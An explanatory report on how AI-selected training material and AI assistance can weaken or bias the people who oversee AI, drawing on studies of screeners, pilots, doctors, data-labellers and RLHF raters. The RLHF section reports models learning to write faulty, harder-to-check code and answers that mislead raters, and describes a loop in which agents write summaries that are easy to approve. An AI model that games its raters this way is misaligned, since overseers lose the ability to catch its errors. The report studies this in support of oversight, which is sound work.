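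These results agree with the laboratory evidence that people judge new cases by their similarity to remembered examples. They also show how a supervisor can misread a training record. If a resident's score rises each month on the same set of AI-selected images, part of the rise may come from knowing those images. Testing the resident on new images selected by the same AI would reveal this, but those images could still leave out the kinds of case the AI misses.

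### Inserting threats into real bags

Real bombs and guns are so rare that an airport screener may never see one at work, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb with the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, they see a message that the threat was fictional. The system also records what share of these threats each screener finds. At many European airports, a screener whose share is too low has to retrain and pass a test before working again.

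The software thus uses the same library of images for practice and for grading. According to the University at Buffalo release, scores may overstate how well screeners would find real threats, which won't be in the library. The US Transportation Security Administration responded, according to the release, by enlarging its libraries and planning to add new images from time to time.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the inserted threats. Each stored threat had appeared about 376 times on average in a year across the airport, so screeners had many chances to become familiar with them.

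Some images were also easy to recognise as fakes. In ratings by 51 screeners, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe or lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but 8% of those of bags. A screener who learns to spot these flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. Since about two-thirds of the images looked realistic, Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose. They didn't test how well the same screeners found unfamiliar threats, so the 88% can't be compared with a figure for real threats.

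Adding targets to a search task can help people find rare ones, but the benefit depends on which targets are added. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in only 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that all contained a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms.

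In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. For some of them, all the inserted trials contained the same letter. These students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. When a fifth of the inserted trials contained the other letter, students got slightly better at finding it. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often in inserted trials.

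The participants were students searching for letters, and inserted items don't always have to match the real targets exactly. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which inserted guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives. But if an AI chose the library and left out one kind of explosive, the exercise might do little to help screeners find it, even while their scores improved.

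### Learning what belongs in a bag

No library can include every possible bomb, so another approach is to teach people what safe objects look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) divided 60 novices into three groups. One learned to name 196 threats, another learned to name 196 safe items of the kind people usually pack, and the third learned half of each set. All three groups then judged 168 bags as safe or dangerous. Half the bags contained a threat. None of these threats had appeared in training, although the first and third groups had seen others of the same types.

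| Training | Dangerous bags found | Safe bags called dangerous | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Safe items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

The last column measures how well people could tell the two kinds of bag apart, whatever their general tendency to answer "dangerous". For each person it is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of dangerous bags they found, F is the share of safe bags they called dangerous, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero.

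People trained only on safe items could therefore tell dangerous bags from safe ones better than people trained only on threats. They missed more of the dangerous bags (38% compared with 26%) but raised far fewer false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bags are dangerous and these rates stay the same. The group trained on threats would find about seven of the ten dangerous bags and stop 376 safe ones. The group trained on safe items would find about six and stop 149, and the group trained on both would find seven and stop 188.

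The misses are more surprising because people trained on safe items had been told to treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous. They still called fewer bags dangerous than the other groups did. Both groups with one-sided training tended to say that a bag contained the kind of item they had studied.

This suggests that knowing correct work well can help an overseer catch errors that nobody thought to include in the training set. But the examples of correct work have to be correct, and the "normal" cases in an AI-selected teaching file may not be.

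### When records decide what pilots practise

In evidence-based training, airlines use accident reports, incident reports and recorded flight data to choose which situations pilots practise, instead of repeating a traditional list of manoeuvres. The aim is to keep practice in line with real flying. Clewley and Nixon cite a training matrix published in 2013 by the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade group. For large passenger aircraft, the matrix includes fuel problems and approaches to landing that are too fast, too steep or otherwise unstable.

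Incident records can show that a traditional drill is too narrow. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, pilots practise engine failures on take-off so often that they quickly interpret any slight abnormality in the simulator as one. But its writer searched a NASA database for reports of business jets abandoning take-off at high speed, and only two of the 175 reports involved a loss of power. An airline could use this finding to add other reasons for stopping to its drills. The reports cover only take-offs that pilots abandoned and reported, so they can't show how often a crew should have stopped but didn't.

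Records can also miss an event because the people involved didn't recognise it. In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic, failed to recognise that the plane had stalled, and crashed. Clewley and Nixon report that 13 other crews from five airlines had experienced similar airspeed failures. At least nine of them either didn't diagnose the problem or mistook it for something else. A database built from the crews' own descriptions could have listed at most four of the 13 as airspeed failures. An airline relying on those entries would have thought the failure much rarer than it was, and might have given it little training time.

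Flight recorders reduce this problem because they record measurements regardless of what the crew believed. But someone still has to decide which patterns in the measurements count as an event, and no record can contain a failure that hasn't happened yet. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, for example, no flight data could include the failure behind its two crashes, in which a faulty sensor reading led new control software to push the nose down. Updates to AI models can likewise introduce errors that no earlier log contains.

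Software that processes the records may narrow them further. *Risk assessment of civil aviation cabin safety incidents* describes a machine-learning model built on NASA's incident reports. The researchers started with 12,967 reports and removed about 36% while cleaning the data, leaving 8,280. Their model assesses risk and doesn't choose training scenarios. An airline that used a similar model to choose scenarios would need to check whether the discarded reports were mostly duplicates and unusable text, or included unusual events that were hard to classify.

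### Typical examples of a dangerous approach

Pilots can train on a scenario and still learn only its most typical form. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in good weather, too high and with its engines at low power. Its pilots had more than 26,000 hours of flying experience between them. The plane then sank quickly and lost speed, and the crew called off the landing 2.5 seconds before it hit a sea wall. Three passengers died.

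Clewley and Nixon suspect that pilots recognise typical examples of an event more easily than unusual ones, much as people recognise a robin as a bird more readily than a penguin. They asked 70 airline pilots to rate how typical three kinds of unstable approach were, from 1 to 9. Excessive speed averaged 5.8, too fast a descent 4.9, and engines at idle 4.7. The Asiana crew had set the engines to idle, which these pilots rated as one of the less typical kinds.

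The survey also found that pilots knew some events mainly from the simulator and others mainly from everyday flying. Both sources can be narrow, since the simulator may repeat one simple version of a fault and most ordinary flights go well. But the pilots only rated written descriptions, so the survey doesn't show that they would recognise an idle-engine approach later than a fast one, or that such a delay explains the Asiana crash.

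### Flying by hand and working out what is wrong

Pilots also worry about losing skills because automation does most of the flying. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without the usual automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to steer turned off.

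The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. When they flew an approach without either aid, they kept to the assigned height all 48 times and strayed from the assigned speed only three times. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing.

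The researchers also secretly switched off the system that normally warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. In the first two failures, other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the fault into trouble | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter (height) | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left the assigned height | 13 |
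| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left the assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, so their main difficulty came afterwards. All five who didn't check another altimeter drifted from their assigned altitude. An overseer could similarly sense that an AI's answer is odd but fail to check it against an independent source.

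Casner and colleagues describe this as a loss of skill through disuse, and pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to make more navigation errors. But nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. Some may never have been good at diagnosing instrument failures, so the study is suggestive evidence of deskilling but can't rule out never-skilling.

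Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's regular training. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three failures. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may not have helped because it covered only a few familiar failures.

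## Where could AI-selected training enter the oversight of AI?

AI developers pay many people to judge what their models produce. These raters compare answers, mark programs as correct or faulty, and flag dangerous advice. Developers use the ratings to test a model and often to train the next one, so a rater is an overseer whose mistakes can end up in the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that somebody has to choose and train overseers, and that how many errors they catch depends on both their ability and how visible the errors are.

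Suppose a model writes booking software for theatres and regularly overlooks the case where two customers buy the last seat at the same moment, so both pay for it. The programmers who rate the model's code ought to catch this, but a firm could use the same model, or a similar one, at every step in preparing them for the job. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, an online essay about data-labelling firms, describes those steps: a firm writes a rubric, finds and tests people, sets them to work and checks what they produce.

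### Who passes the recruitment test?

A firm needs reference answers to test applicants. Suppose applicants must mark 20 programs as correct or faulty, and the pass mark is 85%. The firm prepared the reference answers with the model's help, and they wrongly list as correct four programs that can sell the same seat twice. An applicant who judges every program correctly would score at most 80% and fail.

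| Applicant | Agrees with the 16 right reference answers | Agrees with the 4 wrong ones | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 16 | 0 | 80% | Rejected |
| Shares the model's blind spot | 16 | 4 | 100% | Hired |

With only three wrong reference answers, the applicant who is always right would have scored exactly 85% and passed.

Real applicants also make careless slips. Suppose everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer on 5% of the programs. An applicant who knows about double bookings then has about a 9% chance of passing, and one who doesn't has a 98% chance. If 100 of 1,000 applicants have the blind spot, about 98 of them pass, along with 78 of the other 900. Selection alone has raised the share of people with the blind spot from 10% of applicants to 56% of raters, before anyone has learned anything.

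Scattered mistakes in the reference answers would be easier to notice than systematic ones. If the four wrong answers were typing errors, all the good applicants would score around 80%, and the firm would wonder why hardly anyone passed. When the wrong answers come from a consistent mistake that some applicants also make, those applicants get perfect scores and the test appears to work.

An AI's answers could get into the test if a firm has a model draft them and pays people to approve the drafts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but people who saw them felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. The researchers then scored the model against these labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more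 of the right cases and flags fewer wrong ones. For some labels, F1 was as much as 0.56 higher than when they used labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The labels made with suggestions were no longer an independent standard for judging the model, though they weren't necessarily wrong, since the tasks were subjective.

A firm can also end up with an AI's answers without knowing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had this problem while piloting an experiment with programmers from a crowd-work platform. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They found no forbidden use on a second platform, where they could record participants' screens. A freelancer hired to write reference answers could also secretly use AI. So could an applicant, and if both used the same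 model, the applicant would score 20 out of 20.

Firms seldom publish where their reference answers come from, so it's hard to say how often any of this happens.

### The rubric and the practice examples

A rubric sets out what raters should look for and how they should treat difficult cases. The essay on labelling firms calls the rubric the most underestimated point of control, because a clear one gives reviewers a common language and makes their disagreements measurable. But if a model drafts the list of faults to look for and leaves out simultaneous bookings, every rater works from the same incomplete list, and even a programmer who knows about the problem may decide that checking for it isn't part of the job.

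New raters then practise on examples. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, for instance, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave their raters warm-up examples and checked their error rates before relying on them. A model that selects such examples may leave out double bookings, and one that labels them may mark the faulty programs correct. The medical students who classified coloured squares kept making an AI's mistake after similarly brief exposure, even though they had known the correct rule beforehand. Unlike hospital residents, raters have no later scan to check their answers against, so the reference answer is often their only feedback.

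Experienced raters have some protection, however. A programmer who once spent a weekend refunding double bookings is unlikely to forget the problem because of ten practice examples. People who learned to program from the model are at greater risk.

### AI help while people judge

Raters may also see an AI's critique of the work they are judging, which is one form of scalable oversight. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that methods like this depend on how people reason and what biases they have, which only experiments on people can establish. It calls for research into how well people judge and whether training can improve their judgment.

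*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. Both used two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. An AI answered 75% of them correctly. Participants knew, as raters usually do, that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one on each subject. For each question, they guessed, talked to the AI for as long as they liked, and answered again. A tutorial had taught them how to question the AI, for example by asking for specific facts first and asking about each possible answer separately. Half of them also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

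In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read the AI's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes without AI. The same AI also gave half of them a list of points to look up to help them check its answer. Ten more people did the research with no AI at all.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| Before talking to the AI | 55% |
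| After talking to the AI | 69% |
| After reading arguments for both answers and talking to the AI | 73% |
| **Second study** | |
| Online research alone (10 people) | 73% |
| The AI's answer, then online research | 74% |
| The AI's answer and its list of points, then online research | 73% |
| **The AI alone, in both studies** | 75% |

None of the groups beat the AI, so people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer it gave. Across both groups in the first study, the final figure was 71%, significantly below 75%.

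The average doesn't show how rarely people caught the AI's mistakes. Each of the 192 participants in the first study faced exactly one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) finished with the right answer. Only 40 (21%) got there by catching the AI contradicting itself or working out the answer from what it told them. For another 20, the AI happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation, and the remaining 12 cases were accidents or unexplained. Participants also rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers, which is why they ended up less accurate than the AI.

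Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent. Blind spots often produce consistent mistakes. For example, a model that never accounts for simultaneous bookings will answer any number of questions about its booking program without contradicting itself.

When the AI was wrong, people who had read the arguments for both answers were significantly more accurate than people who hadn't. However, the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

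In the second study, the AI's list of points didn't help. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a layperson to useful information. Worse, people became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them, even though some stood to earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants took any fact that agreed with part of the AI's reasoning as support for its conclusion.

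The accuracy of the ten people without AI varied far more. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, better than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and another two got only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in this group and 4 to 6 in the others. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern is consistent with the AI's answers moving everyone's score towards the AI's own. If so, a developer could lose the few people able to catch what the AI misses without any change in the average score.

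Like most of the medical trials, these studies measure automation bias, not inheritance. They also point to the related habit of confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits what one already believes.

In an earlier and more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a model did better than either the model or people alone. But when Recchia's group reanalysed the answers to factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The successful strategy may simply have been to give their own answer when they knew it and accept the model's when they didn't. If so, the gain came from people knowing things the model didn't, and training them on material the model selected would add little such knowledge.

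The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant to people checking facts in AI answers, and their checks became more accurate. But people relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict with an explanation and a confidence level, and their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. The best results may not require people and AI to check the same item. Using the AI's confidence to send each item to the person or the AI, whichever was likelier to be right, also beat using either alone. That rule is weak in a blind spot, where a model can be confident and wrong.

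### Checks on raters at work

Labelling firms keep testing raters after hiring them. According to Sacra's investor research note *Surge gains from independence and quality*, clients of the labelling firm Surge AI monitor how often raters match reference answers, how often they agree with each other and how much the firm trusts each worker.

A programmer who flags double bookings could do badly on all of these checks. The reference answers count the flags as mistakes, and if most colleagues have the blind spot, the programmer will also disagree with them. Unlike the recruitment test, which only selects people, these checks can change how people rate. Someone who sees "incorrect" after every flagged double booking, and whose income depends on the score, has good reason to stop flagging them. Some will keep their own opinion but give the expected answer, and others will conclude that they were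 wrong, but the developer receives the same rating from both.

The outcome depends on how the firm handles disagreements. The essay on labelling firms also lists peer review and expert decisions among the usual checks. If the flagged program reaches an expert who knows the problem, the rater who seemed least reliable turns out to be the most useful, because their disagreement lets the firm correct its reference answer.

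Sacra also reports that developers increasingly want smaller pools of specialists. Specialists are more likely to know things the model doesn't. But if everyone in a small pool learned from the same material, there may be no one who disagrees.

### From ratings to the next model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second program to predict how people would rate an answer, then adjust the model to score well on those predictions. If raters approve booking programs that sell seats twice, this training doesn't push the model to stop writing them. Raters who learned from an older model can also carry its blind spot into the training of a newer one, so the fault might return after an update had removed it.

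Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. In a pilot, their raters had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model whenever its code passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the raters' habits fairly well.

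After the models were trained, raters approved 14 percentage points more of the programs, but hardly any more of them were correct. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18 points, and the share of wrong answers about the stories by 24 points. The programming model had learned, without anyone intending it, to write faulty code that was harder to read and had errors the raters' tests didn't catch.

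In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged this work. They checked its code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The program that predicted ratings was never given the stories. Under these conditions, a model can only learn to sound right. When they repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

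They didn't repeat the part with human raters or rerun the programming experiment, though they found that its training had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept the general risk and say it has already occurred in products that developers tuned on user feedback. The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters, but the mechanism remains plausible wherever raters can't see enough to tell a right answer from a persuasive one.

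Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this could become a cycle, which they call a potential loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next model on it, and that model writes smoother summaries, which are even easier to approve. They also note that developers increasingly replace human ratings with AI ratings because these are cheaper. Doing so removes the tired overseer, who might still have known about double bookings.

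### Learning to program with an AI's help

Many of the people who supervise AI most closely are programmers, including those at AI companies. Shen and Tamkin tested how learning something new with an AI affects programmers' skills. The experiment came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. It covered how Trio works, what given pieces of code do, and what is wrong with faulty code.

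The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on the questions about finding faults, which is the skill an overseer needs most. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

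Results varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the coding over | 4 | 35% |
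| Had the AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may just have been more curious or more able. Still, the lowest scores came from people who let the AI do the debugging.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic's summary of the experiment describes them as mostly junior. Experience didn't remove the gap, presumably because the library was new to everyone. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. The result is evidence of never-skilling, at least in the short term. The experiment didn't test whether participants inherited the assistant's blind spots, because the quiz didn't focus on errors the assistant tends to make.

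Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI help harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, discusses Shen and Tamkin's result alongside a supervised trial with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. In a set of trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. People in these trials who asked for explanations or hints tended to do better than those who asked for solutions. How well an AI prepares an overseer may therefore depend on what the overseer asks it for.

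### What staff at an AI company report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude for about 60% of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so most of them were supervising Claude for much of the day.

Some engineers feared they were losing the skills needed to supervise Claude, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One worried less about coding unaided than about being able "to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". Another called a solution from Claude "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would see what was wrong with it. A senior engineer who had learned to program without AI said a beginner would now need deliberate effort to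 keep improving.

The employees also learned from Claude. Each day, 42% used it to understand existing code and 55% used it to find and fix errors, the task on which Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer noticed that junior colleagues asked for help less often. If Claude overlooks a weakness whenever it explains a piece of code, the engineer who later reviews Claude's changes to that code may never have heard of the weakness, which a colleague might have mentioned.

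Not everyone was concerned. Some said they learned faster with Claude, and the same senior engineer thought junior colleagues were getting better answers. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if needed. Others saw the change as another step away from low-level detail, like the move to modern programming languages. That comparison is limited because programmers still have to check what an AI writes, whereas they can rely on a language to translate their instructions the same way each time.

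The survey records the engineers' opinions, and nobody tested their skills. Their answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also more than a year old, and staff were already handing more work to Claude. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude's coding tool took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2.

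Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI itself erodes the overseer's skills. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practiced its operator is when it fails. They argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide, because a search engine returns pages to read, while an AI agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the systems change. Their evidence comes from studies of other tools and users' own accounts, not from an experiment that follows overseers over time. Their argument is consistent with what Anthropic's engineers fear, but neither shows how large the loss is.

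### Work that a machine can check

The problem is smaller where something more reliable than a person can check the AI's work. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer verifies every step of a proof, so a false step fails even if the mathematician reading the proof learned from the AI that wrote it. Automatic tests can also check much ordinary code, and in some cases a tool can prove that a program never does a particular thing.

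Somebody still has to specify what the machine should check. A tool might prove that the booking program never sells a seat twice, but only if someone tells it to check for that. Likewise, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a mathematician has to decide whether the statement means what everyone thinks it means. A blind spot can therefore remain in the choice of tests and definitions. But these are much shorter than a whole program or proof, so independent experts could examine them closely.

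AI critics let people check a wider range of work, and in Jain's experiments they made fact-checkers more accurate. A critic that points to a particular line of code or page of a contract gives the rater something to verify. But like any second model, the critic may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

Human judgment matters most where no test can settle a question soon enough. A rater may have to decide whether a legal argument is sound or whether a research plan is worth a year of work. Someone supervising an agent has to decide whether it should delete a set of records before anyone can know whether they were needed. Raters also judge whether an AI reports its own work honestly and whether an answer to a grieving person is kind. For questions like the last one, the only reference answer is what people think, so an AI that shifts raters' opinions also shifts the standard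 by which they judge it.

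## Which training methods keep judgment independent?

An overseer can miss an AI's error because they didn't check its answer, or because they checked and the wrong answer looked right to them. Most countermeasures researchers have tested make people check more often or more carefully. This helps a radiologist who has started to sign AI drafts without checking them, but it does little for one who has learned to see small collapsed lungs as normal. The second radiologist can study the top of every lung and still agree with the draft, so they need correctly labelled examples of the cases the AI misses.

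### Practising on an AI's failures

A trainer can make an AI fail during practice so that trainees learn from experience that it needs checking. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also look up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

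All the students first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand, and all heard that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during practice. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that this could happen, 80% missed the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced it in practice. When the aid missed another fault later, the rates were similar, at 22% and 18%, presumably because everyone had experienced a failure by then.

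The practice didn't help against a different kind of failure, when the aid reported a fault at the end of the test but named the wrong cause. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people practised with wrong diagnoses instead. They later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. A resident who practises on AI drafts that name the wrong disease may therefore still not look for diseases that a draft leaves out.

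Two years later, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar aid that made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session (*Misuse of automation*). Half the students had also seen it make a wrong diagnosis at the start. Only 2 of these 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. The table shows separate results for students who saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and those who saw 20.

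| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all of the benefit was in the shorter session. These numbers are too small to show that the protection wears off within two hours, but they give no reason to think it lasts for years.

In the longer session, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and they didn't take significantly longer. Extra checking would be a greater burden in a hospital, where a second look at an X-ray takes time and may lead to a scan.

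Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis did so even though they had called up every reading needed to show it was wrong. Four of those five had apparently looked at the readings without taking them in.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The spacecraft experiments suggest that practice can at least reduce it for a while, but the students in them had learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid. Someone who had learned about faults from the aid might check every reading and still see nothing wrong. A general warning takes less effort than practice, but in Vicente and Matute's experiments it only partly stopped people from keeping an AI's errors.

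### Human teachers with an AI's data

The McGill students who learned tumour surgery from an AI tutor ended up moving more slowly than untutored students, although the tutor had never taught speed. The same laboratory later tested whether human teachers could make better use of an AI's measurements. In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (2025), Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues randomly assigned medical students to three kinds of teaching and analysed results from 87 of them.

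An AI tracked five measures, including bleeding risk and the force on each instrument. It detected an error whenever a student strayed too far from the surgeons' standard for more than a second. Some students heard the correction from the AI. Others heard a surgical resident read out the same words. The rest had a resident who saw the AI's alerts but could explain the problem in their own way. Afterwards, all the students did a longer and more realistic operation without feedback, which the AI scored from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

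| Who corrected the student | Average score on the realistic operation |
|---|---|
| The AI | −0.35 |
| A resident reading out the AI's words | −0.32 |
| A resident using their own words | −0.14 |

Students whose teacher could speak freely scored 0.20 points higher than students with the AI tutor (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34), and their operations carried less risk of bleeding and injury. In an earlier trial at the laboratory, the AI tutor did better than experts who couldn't see its data. So both the measurements and the teacher's freedom to interpret them seem to matter.

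However, a single resident taught everyone in the most successful group, so part of the gain may come from that resident's teaching skill. The AI also prompted the teaching and scored the result. If it misses some part of good surgery, neither its alerts nor its scores will cover that part. A human teacher might notice the gap and fill it, but this trial couldn't detect that. To detect it, the researchers would need surgeons who didn't know how each student had trained to judge the operations, and would need to examine untaught skills as they did in the earlier study.

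This method needs a teacher beside each student throughout. The students also reported more frustration and mental effort than those who had only the AI tutor.

Experts can also supply the answers and leave the tutoring to an AI. *Radiology AI training and assessment* (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, 2025) describes RadBytes, a teaching platform where trainees write reports on X-rays and a language model gives them feedback based on expert-verified interpretations. Because the model doesn't read the images, it can't pass on image-reading errors, but it also can't point to an abnormality that a trainee has missed.

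### Judging before the AI answers

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's keeps that answer independent. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony, either before or after they saw an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, people who judged first gave verdicts closer to what the testimony indicated. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first appeared to help in one experiment, but the benefit wasn't significant in the other, which had more participants and more cases.

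Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects that judgment, but not necessarily later ones. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people's first answers still drifted towards the AI's bias. Unaided practice didn't protect people who sorted coloured squares either, once they started getting advice from a biased AI. Practising without the AI teaches people the task, but not where the AI goes wrong. By the time the AI's answer differs from theirs on a close case, they have seen it get all the clear ones right, and they may conclude that their own rule was slightly off.

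A first answer is more useful if someone records it and acts on it. In the German rheumatology trial, some students abandoned correct diagnoses. If a clinic recorded trainees' first answers and sent every disagreement to a senior doctor, that doctor could restore many of the correct diagnoses that trainees abandon.

This takes up senior doctors' time, since many of the disagreements would be false alarms. It also can't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

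Supervisors could also use recorded first answers to detect when a trainee is picking up the AI's blind spots. Suppose a resident's unaided readings increasingly match the AI's on X-rays where a later scan proves both wrong. A supervisor who saw this trend could step in before the resident qualified.

### Reminders about responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether doctors check an AI more carefully when they know they will take the blame for its mistakes. The study included 96 licensed physicians in four groups of 24. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their own.

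One group read that doctors were fully responsible for the outcome, and another read that doctors and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group got a reminder about responsibility whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's. The last column of the table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
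|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 50% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 72% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no significant difference. Shared responsibility significantly widened the confidence gap, and the drop in accuracy was close to significant. The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 4 to 21).

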